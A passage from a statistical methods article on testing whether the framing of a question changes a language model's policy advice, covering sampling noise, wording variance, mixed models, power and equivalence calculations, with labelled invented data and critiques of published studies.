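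They also rewrote both frames into one sentence that gave both percentages, and recommendations then differed in only 6.7% of cases, close to the 7.1% for repeats. Since the gain and loss prompts had become the same text, this is a second measurement of sampling noise. It confirms that the procedure doesn't create differences where there are none, but it doesn't show that the model has become less sensitive to framing. Standardizing users' questions in this way may be useful in practice, though a sentence that always puts the chance of success first may be a frame itself.

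Paraphrases make a more demanding baseline because they capture both the model's sensitivity to new wording and the randomness of drawing a new answer. In Hwang and colleagues' results across six model families, value-tinted framing changed the decision more often than paraphrasing did by an average of 21.3 percentage points, and temporal framing by 8.6 points. For vivid framing, the average gap was about zero. Vivid descriptions changed 17.4% of Llama's decisions, but paraphrases alone changed 18.5%, so the 17.4% rate does not by itself show a framing effect. The paper's headline figure, an average flip rate of 28.6%, does not subtract the paraphrase baseline.

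The study doesn't measure how often the decision changes when the same prompt is rerun, so it can't show how much of the paraphrase rate comes from the new wording. Hwang and colleagues took ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and counted the majority as the decision. This removes most sampling noise when the model strongly favors one option. But if the model picks one of the two options with a probability of 60%, and ties are broken at random, two majority votes on the identical prompt still differ 39% of the time. Some of the 18.5% could therefore be sampling noise.

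Hwang and colleagues also counted the decisions that changed with a large shift in the answer probabilities. For Llama, these made up 9.2% of all vivid cases but only 1.0% of paraphrase cases. Most of its paraphrase flips apparently occurred where the answer probabilities were already close. The difference was in the same direction but much smaller for Mistral (8.2% against 6.1%) and Qwen (13.2% against 10.1%). Vivid descriptions may therefore have a modest effect that the overall flip rate does not show.

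It is unclear how big a shift Hwang and colleagues count as large. They set the threshold at a distance of 0.3, which they describe as 30 percentage points. However, some of the distances they report have standard deviations above 0.7, which is impossible for a measure that runs from 0 to 1. They probably added up the differences without halving the sum, in which case 0.3 is a shift of 15 percentage points.

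The study's design also favors large framing effects in the comparison with paraphrases. The researchers first found which option a model preferred, then framed the scenario or the options to favor the other one. When several rewrites passed the quality checks, they kept the one with the highest score, and clearly noticeable frames scored higher. The paraphrases favored neither option. Rewriting a scenario to emphasize certain values may also change far more of the text than translating it into another language and back. The gap of 21.3 points is good evidence that deliberate reframing can change a model's decisions, but it doesn't estimate how often two users who happen to describe the same problem differently would get different advice.

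The size of the rewordings matters even more in the study by Lee and colleagues. Their baseline came from four versions of one framing that differed only in the phrase joining the two roles, such as "You are both a buyer and a seller" and "You are a buyer as well as a seller". They did not reword the other two framings or the descriptions of the roles. Across all models, the distance between framings was 0.283 and the distance between these rewordings was 0.032, a ratio of nearly nine to one that depends on the rewordings being very small.

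Lee and colleagues' data include a rewording with a larger effect. They ran each prompt with the two roles in both orders, which doesn't change the content. Swapping the order produced an average distance of only 0.040, but 0.254 for the buyer and seller. For the pair of moral philosophies, it produced 0.097, compared with 0.123 between framings, so a baseline that included order would leave little room for a framing effect on that pair. The average effect of order is still too small to explain the overall gap between 0.283 and 0.032.

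Lee and colleagues varied how an instruction was given, not how the same facts were described. One of their prompts lists what to do "as" each character, so an answer in two parts is a natural response, and such answers were more common under that prompt. The form of the answers changed much more than their average position between the two roles. In policy advice, a similar frame would turn "adopt" into "here are the arguments on each side" without making the model more favorable to either side.

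### Ruling out both kinds of noise

A study can separate framing from both kinds of noise by measuring the disagreement rates between repeats of one prompt, between wordings of one frame, and between frames. If we treat the shares in the table as the true probabilities, the three rates for the invented licensing data are as follows.

| Two answers come from | Disagreement (invented data) |
|---|---|
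| The same sentence | 48.24% |
| Different sentences in the same frame | 49.25% |
| Different frames | 50.00% |

The differences look small because, with two options, disagreement rises only with the square of the shift in probability. Converted back into percentage points, the step from 48.24% to 49.25% means that two wordings of one frame typically differ by about 10 points in their "adopt" rate. The step from 49.25% to 50.00% corresponds to a framing effect of about nine points. A tester with only repeats as a baseline would attribute the whole rise from 48.24% to 50.00% to the frame, which is equivalent to a shift of 13 points.

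The disagreement rate between wordings is the most useful of the three for isolating the frame's effect, because it already includes sampling noise. Comparing it with the rate between repeats shows how to improve the test. If rewordings disagree no more often than repeats do, more calls will make the test more precise. If they disagree much more often, the test needs more reworded sentences.

The wordings in the baseline should cover both frames, change about as much of the text as switching frames does, and include new versions of the sentence that carries the frame. The tester should write them before seeing any answers. Someone who had already seen the results in the table could drop "remain" and "still happen" as poor examples of the second frame, which would raise the estimated effect from 10 points to more than 16.

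## How much of the variation comes from each source?

Disagreement rates show how much the advice on one policy varies across repeats, wordings and frames. Testing many policies adds two sources of variation. The language model supports some policies more than others, and a frame may affect the advice on some policies more than on others. A mixed model, a standard statistical tool for layered data, estimates all the sources together.

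### One term for each source

Score an answer as 1 if it recommends adoption and 0 if it doesn't. The mixed model treats each score as a sum:

Y = μ + S + F + SF + W + R

- μ is the average score over the whole test.
- S is the difference between the scenario's average and μ.
- F is the average effect of the frame over all scenarios.
- SF, the frame-by-scenario term, is the extra effect that the frame has in this particular scenario.
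- W is the difference between one wording and the average for its frame in that scenario.
- R is the difference between one answer and the probability of "adopt" for its prompt, so it changes from repeat to repeat.

The table gives new, invented values for the true probabilities of "adopt" for the licensing rule and a second rule that would require developers to report serious incidents. Each frame has two wordings.

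| Scenario (invented data) | "Prevents", wording 1 | "Prevents", wording 2 | "Lets happen", wording 1 | "Lets happen", wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing rule | 70% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Reporting rule | 95% | 85% | 65% | 55% |

The overall average is 65%. The licensing rule is 10 points below it, and the "prevents" frame adds 10 points on average. But that frame raises the adoption rate less for the licensing rule than for the reporting rule, so the frame-by-scenario term subtracts 5. Wording 1 adds 10, which gives the 70% in the table. R is +30 points if the model answers "adopt" and −70 otherwise.

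### Splitting the total variance

By the law of total variance, the variance of Y is the variance of the group averages plus the average variance inside the groups:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Here X is whatever defines the groups. Grouping by scenario separates the variance between scenarios from the variance within them. Applying the law again inside each scenario, with frames as the groups, and then inside each frame, with wordings as the groups, gives

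Var(Y) = Var_S(E[Y | S]) + E_S[Var_F(E[Y | S, F])] + E_{S,F}[Var_W(E[Y | S, F, W])] + E_{S,F,W}[Var_R(Y | S, F, W)]

This is the formula that Romanou and colleagues used for Brittlebench, with a term for the frame. That term can itself be split into two parts. If the frame shifts scenario s by d_s, and the test uses both frames equally often, the variance between the two frames is d_s²/4. Its average over scenarios is (mean of d)²/4 + Var(d)/4, where the first part comes from the average framing effect and the second from the differences between scenarios.

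For the eight prompts in the table, treated as the only prompts there are, the variance components are as follows.

| Source (invented data) | How to get it | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Variance of the averages 55% and 75% | 0.0100 | 4.4% |
| Frame | Average shift of 20 points: 0.2²/4 | 0.0100 | 4.4% |
| Frame by scenario | Shifts of 10 and 30 points: 0.01/4 | 0.0025 | 1.1% |
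| Wording | Average variance between the two wordings | 0.0063 | 2.7% |
| Repeat | Average of p(1 − p) over the eight prompts | 0.1988 | 87.4% |
| Total | 0.65 × 0.35 | 0.2275 | 100% |

A frame that lowers support by 20 points on average accounts for only 4.4% of the variance. The share is small because a single yes-or-no answer depends mostly on chance when the probabilities are far from 0 and 1. The share also depends on how often each frame is used. If nine prompts in ten used the same frame, the variance from the frame would drop to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.0036, even though the model would be just as sensitive to framing. A tester should therefore report the framing effect in percentage points and use the variance shares to find out where the uncertainty comes from.

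The recommendations "adopt", "reject" and "uncertain" have no natural numerical values, so the tester can score each option separately, as 1 when the model recommends it and 0 otherwise. The tester then splits the variance for each option and adds up the results. The three total variances sum to 1 − Σp², the disagreement formula used earlier.

Psychologists have worked this way since the 1960s and call the method generalizability theory. As *Reducing Attenuation Bias in Regression Analyses Involving Rating Scale Data* explains, researchers estimate separate variance components for the subjects they want to measure and for sources of error such as raters and occasions. They combine these into a generalizability coefficient, which is the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. In a framing test, wordings correspond to raters and repeats to occasions.

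Suppose a tester wants to know which policies are most affected by framing. In the example, the framing effects of 10 and 30 points have a variance of 0.01. With two wordings per frame and one answer per wording, the error in each estimated effect has a variance of about 0.205. The coefficient is therefore 0.05, and the estimates are nearly useless for ranking the policies. Fifty repeats per wording raise the coefficient to 0.49. Unlimited repeats would raise it only to 0.62, because the error from the choice of wordings would remain.

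### Fixed frames and random wordings

The mixed model treats each source as either fixed or random. The frame is fixed because the tester specifically chose "prevents" and "lets happen" and wants to know the difference between those two. The wordings are random because the four sentences under each frame stand for other sentences a user might have written. Someone repeating the study would keep the frames but could write new sentences.

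In the earlier invented test, which had four wordings per frame and 200 calls per wording, the frames differed by 10 points. If we treat the wordings as fixed, only the randomness of the calls counts, and the standard error of the gap (its typical estimation error) is about 2.5 points. If we treat the wordings as random, the variation between them counts too, and the standard error is about 5 points. The gap is then about two standard errors instead of four, which is consistent with the weak result of the earlier permutation test.

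*TRIAGE* (2024), which tests models on ethical decisions in simulated mass-casualty events, similarly treats the prompt type as fixed, and the question and the syntax as random. Each model answered every question nine times, once for each combination of three prompt types and three variations in syntax. Treating the syntax as random is right in principle, but three variations are too few to estimate precisely how much syntax matters in general.

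Whether scenarios are fixed or random depends on what the tester wants to claim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) focuses on this question in AI 800-3, and NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, summarizes that publication. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the larger set of similar questions the test could have used. Their estimates are often nearly the same, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it allows for the choice of questions. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For policy advice, "the frame changes this model's answers on these 20 policies" corresponds to benchmark accuracy, and "the frame changes this model's policy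 advice" to generalized accuracy.

NIST's statistical model is a generalized linear mixed model. The simple sum above can predict impossible probabilities, such as 105% when a helpful wording adds 10 points to a policy that already has 95% support. A generalized model avoids this by adding the effects on another scale, usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and converting the result back to a probability. On that scale, an effect of −0.8 lowers a probability of 50% to 31% but lowers 95% only to about 90%. A frame can have the same effect on every policy in log-odds but very different effects in percentage points, so the size of the frame-by-scenario component depends on the scale.

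NIST applied the generalized model to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It treats each question's difficulty as a random effect and separates the variance between questions from inconsistency within one question. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the tested models averaged about 83% on both the table-reading and logical-fallacy tasks. Their results were more consistent within a single table question than within a single fallacy question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. NIST notes that the generalized model gives narrower intervals when it fits the data but rests on more assumptions than simple averaging does.

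### Sampling noise that looks like a wording effect

It may seem natural to measure wording noise by averaging the repeats for each wording and then computing the variance of those averages. This overstates it, just as the raw distance between two frames overstates a framing effect. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, write the problem as

variance of the averages ≈ true variance between prompts + σ² / n

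where σ² is the variance between repeats of one prompt and n is the number of repeats.

In the invented data with four wordings per frame, the raw variance of the wording averages within a frame was 0.0051, and σ² was about 0.24. With 200 calls per wording, σ²/n is 0.0012. Subtracting this from the raw variance leaves 0.0039, so wordings of one frame typically differ from their average by 6 points, compared with 7 if calculated from the raw variance. The table shows the average results a tester would get from the raw variance with fewer calls.

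| Calls per wording (invented data) | True wording variance | Added by sampling noise | Apparent spread between wordings (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0039 | 0.0482 | 23 points |
| 25 | 0.0039 | 0.0096 | 12 points |
| 200 | 0.0039 | 0.0012 | 7 points |

With five calls per wording, more than 90% of the apparent variation between wordings would be sampling noise. The tester might conclude that the model is extremely sensitive to phrasing, and that this sensitivity hides the framing effect, when the test only needs more calls per wording.

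Kunievsky and Evans's rule of thumb is that this simple method is reasonably stable only when most prompts have at least 20 to 30 responses and very few have fewer than about five. The rule suits their data better than it suits yes-or-no advice. They asked five open models from the LLaMA and Gemma families for numerical estimates, such as the hours people spend waiting each day. Each question had 12 versions with different facts and ten paraphrases made by translation through other languages. The models gave 25 answers to each prompt at temperature 1. On average, 38.5% of the variance came from the facts (which the paper calls intent), 15.7% from the paraphrase and 45.8% from repeats. The variance between repeats was about three times the variance between paraphrases, so with 25 answers per prompt, the noise from repeats inflated the paraphrase variance by only roughly an eighth. In the licensing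 data, the variance between repeats is about 60 times the variance between wordings, so 25 calls per prompt would make the wording variance look more than three times as large as it is.

As their main correction, Kunievsky and Evans instead fit a mixed model by restricted maximum likelihood. The model estimates all the components together and pulls the averages of sparsely sampled prompts toward the overall mean. When they refitted it with only five answers per prompt, the paraphrase share was 15.8%, almost the same as with 25. The rule of thumb therefore applies to testers who use raw averages. In a balanced design, subtracting σ²/n from the variance of those averages has much the same effect as fitting the mixed model.

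Their study has no separate term for framing. It counts any difference between two descriptions of the same facts as paraphrase, and the authors acknowledge that small changes in framing may have slipped into the paraphrases. Two people compared a sample of 200 paraphrases with the originals, and one judged that 95% kept the meaning, the other 91%. Some questions were far more sensitive to paraphrasing than the average. Paraphrasing accounted for 69% of the variance in Gemma 27B's answers when the question was how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events.

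A low wording share can also be misleading. The two smallest LLaMA models' answers varied so much from repeat to repeat that every other share was small, so they had a low paraphrase share but also responded little to the facts. For categorical answers such as loan approvals, the paper replaces variance with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is, and computes it directly from the observed frequencies. With 25 answers per prompt, this brings back the problem that the mixed model solved, because chance differences between the frequencies count as effects of wording.

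### Paraphrase uncertainty and sampling uncertainty

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's uncertainty about a question into paraphrase uncertainty, which is variation between phrasings, and sampling uncertainty, which is variation between answers to one phrasing. It applies the law of total variance to embeddings of the answers, so free text doesn't have to be sorted into categories first. The total variance is the sum of the variances of the embedding's dimensions, and the prompt sensitivity ratio is the paraphrase part divided by the total.

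The ratio is above zero even for a model whose answers don't depend on phrasing, for the same reason that raw averages overstate wording noise. Cox and colleagues give the approximate baseline as 1/n, where n is the number of answers per paraphrase. They collected 12 answers to each question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, using the older open model Llama 2-Chat. With two paraphrases and six answers each, the ratio was 38.0%, compared with a baseline of 16.7%. With six paraphrases and two answers each, it was 53.5%, compared with 50.0%. Nearly all of this higher ratio is the baseline, so it doesn't indicate greater sensitivity to phrasing. Models should therefore be compared only under the same design. With two paraphrases, for example, Llama 2-Chat's 38.0% was higher than the 34.0% for Llama 2-Base, the version without post-training.

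The paper also tested whether uncertainty could predict which answers were wrong, using a score where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect prediction. For GPT-3.5 on the trivia questions, 12 answers to one paraphrase scored 83.5, while three answers to each of four paraphrases scored 87.4. In these data, adding paraphrases improved prediction more than repeating the same one. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the size of the gain may be different for current models.

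### Why published wording shares disagree

Messing (2026) gives the most detailed accounting in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. His framework, Total Evaluation Error, uses a mixed model with terms for the test item, the prompt version, the temperature, the language model, their pairwise interactions, and the repeat. Items and prompt versions are random effects, while temperature and the language model are fixed effects because researchers choose them deliberately.

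In two applications, one on safety ratings and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. More data doesn't solve this problem, which is a version of the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In simulations based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, Messing built the usual 95% intervals from one judge model and one prompt. With 2,000 matches, these intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one setup.

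Most of the variance in the average safety rating came from the judge models. Three judges rated 141 responses as safe or unsafe. Overall differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The prompt version alone contributed less than 0.5%, but its interaction with the judge contributed 12.4%, which suggests that changing the prompt moved different judges in different directions. These prompts were instructions to the judges, so the result doesn't show how much a model's own advice depends on the wording of the question.

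Messing's other test used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and needed no judge. The prompt terms together accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt versions. Messing had excluded a fifth version that left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies to it ran too long and were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance to 70%, which supports Hua and colleagues' argument that scoring can make a model appear sensitive to its prompt.

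Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, attributed roughly half of the variance in most open models to the prompt. That figure is an upper bound because it includes sampling noise. Part of the gap between it and Messing's 2.7% comes from differences in the prompts and the models tested. Brittlebench damaged and padded the questions themselves, while Messing required every version to keep the same question, task and answer format.

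The two studies also divide by different totals. Brittlebench reports a share of the variance of single answers, and Messing reports a share of the variance of an average over many answers. In the licensing data with four wordings per frame, wording accounts for 0.0039 / (0.0039 + 0.2412), or 1.6%, of the variance of a single answer. For the same model and prompts, averaging over four wordings and 800 calls divides the wording variance by 4 and the repeat variance by 800, so wording accounts for 76% of the variance of the average.

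The choice of total also affects how much a prompt's effect on individual questions counts. If a new layout makes some questions easier and others harder, Brittlebench counts those changes in full. They nearly cancel in Messing's average over 200 questions and four prompt versions, because his formula divides their variance by 800. His result is the better guide to whether a benchmark score is stable, while Brittlebench's measure is closer to what a user experiences when asking one question.

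In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models and ten reasoning methods 30 times each on six benchmarks, and attributed only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance to repeat effects. This figure is easy to misread because it covers only runs in which a system did better or worse across a whole benchmark. If a model gets one question right in one run and a different question right in the next, the change falls into the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the variance. Most sampling noise on individual questions would therefore appear in that remainder.

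### Measuring each source under the same settings

These methods assume that the tester measures every source of variation on the same system. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, show what can go wrong otherwise. Earlier researchers had given language models questions from international values surveys and placed the models on a map of the world's cultures. Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models ten such questions, for example about trust in other people or whether abortion is justifiable, to find out whether the positions were more than noise. For each model and question, they computed

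(standard deviation across random seeds + standard deviation across prompts) / standard deviation across models

A ratio above 1 means that noise exceeds the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%) and above 2 in 14.

For the open models, the figure for random seeds came from ten runs of one prompt at temperature 1, and the figure for prompts came from 30 versions at temperature zero. The two figures measure different things, because temperature zero can exaggerate a small difference between prompts or hide a large one, as the earlier licensing figures showed. Suppose a model barely favors "yes" on half the versions of a yes-or-no question and barely favors "no" on the other half. The standard deviations across seeds at temperature 1 and across prompts at temperature zero are then both about 0.5. Their sum is 1.0, twice the largest standard deviation that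 a score of 0 or 1 can have.

Nguyen and Ahmad used each provider's default temperature for the commercial models, although they give a temperature of zero for all models when describing the prompt variance. If the commercial models sampled at random, each of the 30 answers already included sampling noise, and the formula counted that noise again when it added the noise from the seeds. The seed figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was zero on every question, and Nguyen and Ahmad describe it as a lower bound.

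Adding standard deviations also overstates the total, because the variances of independent sources add, not their standard deviations. The correct total is at most 29% smaller than the formula's, which is a deliberately cautious upper bound. Even after a 29% reduction, a ratio above 2 stays above 1.4, so the 14 highest cases would still fail the test, but many of the other 35 might pass.

The 30 prompts also combine ten ways of describing the respondent, such as "an average person", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. Tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. A combative prompt is arguably a different social situation, not just another wording, so a mixed model should give tone its own fixed term and treat the ten descriptions as random. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of the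 29 other prompts differently from the reference prompt. With one answer per prompt, it is impossible to tell how many of those changes came from tone, description or chance.

A sounder design would run all 30 prompts several times on each model, at the temperature its users get, and fit a single mixed-effects model to all the answers. Running each prompt ten times would take 300 calls per model and question, compared with about 40 in the study. A tester with a smaller budget could use fewer prompts, as long as each one still had more than one answer.

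## How many samples, wordings and scenarios does a test need?

The numbers depend on the conclusion the tester wants. To compare two exact prompts, the tester needs only enough repeated samples of each. A conclusion about the frame also requires several wordings, and a conclusion about policy advice in general requires many scenarios.

### Runs for two exact prompts

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. Testers usually aim for 80%. Suppose "adopt" has probability p₁ under one prompt and p₂ under the other, and the tester runs each prompt n times. The gap between the two observed shares then has a standard error of

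SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

At the 5% threshold, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time. To fall short only 20% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

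For 50% against 60%, this is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 runs per frame.

| "Adopt" under one frame | "Adopt" under the other | Runs per frame for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 65% | 167 |
| 50% | 70% | 91 |
| 50% | 80% | 36 |
| 90% | 95% | 432 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. A five-point gap takes fewer runs to detect when the recommendation rates are near 90% than when they are near 50%, because the answers vary less from call to call. Fisher's exact test is more cautious, so it requires about 5% more runs than this formula gives for a 10-point gap and nearly 20% more for a 30-point gap.

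The earlier invented test, with 20 runs per frame, was far too small. If the true "adopt" rates were 60% and 35%, the test would need 59 runs per frame for 80% power, and 20 runs give only about 37%. Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find. With 20 runs per frame, a gap has to be about 30 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true gap of 25 points.

### What ten identical answers show

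If a model gives a different recommendation with probability p, the chance of ten identical answers to the same prompt is (1 − p)^10, which is 5% when p is 26%. Ten identical answers therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only a probability above 26%, though testers often call a recommendation stable on that basis. Lowering that limit below 5% takes 59 identical answers, and lowering it below 1% takes 299.

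The usual formula for a confidence interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails badly when all ten answers agree. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a normal distribution. With ten identical answers, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contain the true success rate. They drew true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated thousands of datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 answers. Even with 100 answers, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

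That 92.5% is an average over all rates, and the normal formula does worst near 0% and 100%. If the true "adopt" rate is 95%, 20 calls all return "adopt" 36% of the time, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width at 100%, which misses the true rate. With 19 "adopt" answers out of 20, it gives a range from 85% to an impossible 105%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives: the Wilson interval, which gives 76% to 99% in this case, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. Both are easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the normal formula for a nearly unanimous model. With several hundred runs and rates between 20% and 80%, the methods give almost the same answer.

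### Why more calls can't replace more wordings

Suppose the wordings of one frame have "adopt" rates that vary around the frame's average with a standard deviation τ. A tester writes W wordings for each frame and makes N calls per frame, divided equally among them. The standard error of the framing effect is

SE = √( 2 × [τ²/W + σ²/N] )

where σ² is the variance between repeats of one wording. Extra calls reduce only the second term. The table uses invented values: an average "adopt" rate of 50%, a τ of 0.10 and a σ² of 0.24. Every row has 1,000 calls per frame.

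| Wordings per frame | Calls per wording | Standard error | Standard error with unlimited calls | Smallest effect detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.143 | 0.141 | 40 points |
| 4 | 250 | 0.074 | 0.071 | 21 points |
| 20 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.032 | 11 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.026 | 0.014 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 6 points |

With one wording per frame, a million calls would be barely more informative than a thousand. A thousand calls to one wording give as much information about the frame as 24 calls that each use a new wording. The last column is too optimistic for the top rows, because a tester with few wordings has to estimate τ from very little data, and a tester with one wording can't estimate it at all.

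Repeating a prompt adds statistical power only for conclusions about that prompt. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) applies the textbook power formula to model answers. In its example, a test would detect a small effect 52% of the time with 100 people and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,000 model answers. These figures are correct if every answer is an independent draw from the population under study, but repeated calls are independent draws from a single prompt's recommendation distribution.

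Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against using such formulas uncritically. Lin cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which a standard power formula, applied to statistics from model-generated answers, gave a sample size that was far too small because the answers varied much less than people's do. Lin advises researchers to count independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of raw answers, and to estimate the variance from a pilot on the model itself. For complicated designs, Lin prefers simulation, in which the tester assumes plausible rates, generates thousands of artificial datasets, runs the planned analysis on each, and counts how often it finds the effect.

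The permutation test that shuffles whole wordings needs at least four wordings per frame to reach p < 0.05. With three, there are only 20 ways to divide the six wordings, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four, the smallest is 0.029, but the test usually has little power. In the earlier invented test, which had four wordings per frame and 200 calls to each, a t-test on the wording averages would detect a true effect of 10 points only about 38% of the time. Nine or ten wordings per frame would raise that to 80%.

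If wordings cost nothing, the best design would be one call to each of 1,000 wordings. In practice, someone has to check that each wording keeps the facts and the frame. For a fixed budget, the best number of calls per wording is

k = √( (cost of a wording / cost of a call) × σ²/τ² )

If checking a wording costs 100 times as much as a call, the invented values give k = √(100 × 24), or about 49. A language model could write wordings for almost nothing, but some of its paraphrases would change the facts, and more calls would not correct that.

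### What further scenarios add

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on a set of questions. It also works for comparing two frames on a set of scenarios:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of scenarios, δ is the average effect the tester wants to detect, K is the number of calls per frame in each scenario, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between repeats under the two frames. ω² is the variance of the true framing effect between scenarios. Increasing K shrinks the σ² terms but does not change ω².

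In Miller's worked example, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The 969 figure uses an ω² of 1/9, but he describes scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which give an ω² of 1/12 and about 727 questions. Either number is far more than most sets of policy scenarios contain.

Framing tests can look for larger effects. In the six invented scenarios from earlier, the frame changed the "adopt" rate by between −10 and +25 points, with an average of +10. The variance of those changes is 0.016, and sampling noise from the 100 calls per frame accounts for about 0.005 of it. The remaining variance between scenarios, ω², is about 0.011, which gives a standard deviation of 10.6 points. To detect an average effect of 10 points with 80% power, a tester would need the following.

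| Calls per frame in each scenario (invented data) | Scenarios needed | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 386 | 772 |
| 10 | 47 | 940 |
| 100 | 13 | 2,600 |
| Unlimited | 9 | – |

(The lowest two scenario counts should be about two higher, because the tester has to estimate the variance from so few scenarios.)

Making one call per frame in each of many scenarios requires the fewest calls, but writing 386 realistic policy problems would cost far more than the calls. This design also estimates only the average effect, not the effect in any particular scenario. For most testers, 10 to 50 calls per frame in a few dozen scenarios is a better compromise.

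The same limit applies to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), which tests whether models can improve the software that runs them. With 27 independent lineages, the smallest average gain it could detect with 80% power is about 6.4 to 6.7 points. The paper estimates that unlimited repeats would lower this only to about 5.9 points, because most of the variation is between lineages. That estimate depends on an untested assumption about how noisy each run is, and assuming noisier runs would lower it to about 2.1 points.

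Comparing the frames within each scenario, as in the earlier paired test, also greatly reduces the number of scenarios needed. Miller recommends the same pairing for comparing models, since models tend to do poorly on the same questions. If "adopt" rates vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 25 points, a tester who wrote separate scenarios for each frame would need about 102 per frame, compared with 13 paired scenarios.

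Scenarios also have to be independent. Ten versions of the licensing rule, each for a different industry, are closer to one scenario than to ten. Miller calls such a group a cluster and recommends standard errors that account for similarity between answers in the same cluster. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, where each passage has only a few questions, the two differed by 10%.

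Ignoring clusters can produce a false finding. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) studies whether code quality affects how much text models process during review. In its pilot, three models reviewed the same code changes. Treating all the reviews as independent gave a p-value of 0.044. Clustering them by code change raised it to 0.19, and clustering by repository raised it to 0.25.

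Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that they gave confidence intervals with the wrong coverage in small datasets. Lin considers fewer than about 20 clusters risky, and advises treating results from fewer than five only as descriptions of the cases tested. A tester with scenarios from only four policy areas should report each area separately and make no claim about policy in general.

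Adding scenarios can also average out wording noise, but only if the tester writes new sentences for each scenario, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

### Showing that a frame makes little difference

To support a claim of stability, the tester needs an equivalence test, not just a high p-value. The tester first sets a margin, such as five points, below which an effect is too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the effect is at least that large. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one against an effect of +5 points or more and one against −5 or less. If both p-values are below 0.05, the effect is probably within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

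If the true effect is zero and the "adopt" rate is p under both frames, the number of runs per frame for 80% power with a margin of Δ is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

The 1.645 is the cutoff for a one-sided test at 5%. The 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failing on each side, or 20% in total. For a rate of 50% and a margin of five points, n is about 1,700, more than four times the number needed to detect a 10-point effect. With fewer than about 540 runs, the test can't succeed even if the two observed shares are identical, because the confidence interval would still extend past the margin.

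A small true effect increases the number of runs needed further. If the frame shifts the rate by two points, showing that the effect is under five points takes about 3,400 runs per frame. If the true effect is zero, widening the margin to 10 points cuts the requirement to about 430 runs per frame. The tester should choose the margin before seeing the data, based on how much a shift would matter to users. A five-point shift means the frame changes the recommendation for roughly one user in 20.

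These numbers apply to two exact prompts. If results vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.10, a tester would need at least 69 wordings per frame to show that the frame's effect is under five points, even with unlimited calls. It is therefore much harder to show that a model is insensitive to framing than to show that its answers to two particular prompts are nearly the same.

### Testing many frames and models

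Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, asked 23 models to agree or disagree with proposed decisions in 14 ethical scenarios, phrasing each decision in four ways, some with a "not". One test per model and scenario makes 322 tests. If phrasing never mattered, about 16 of them would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

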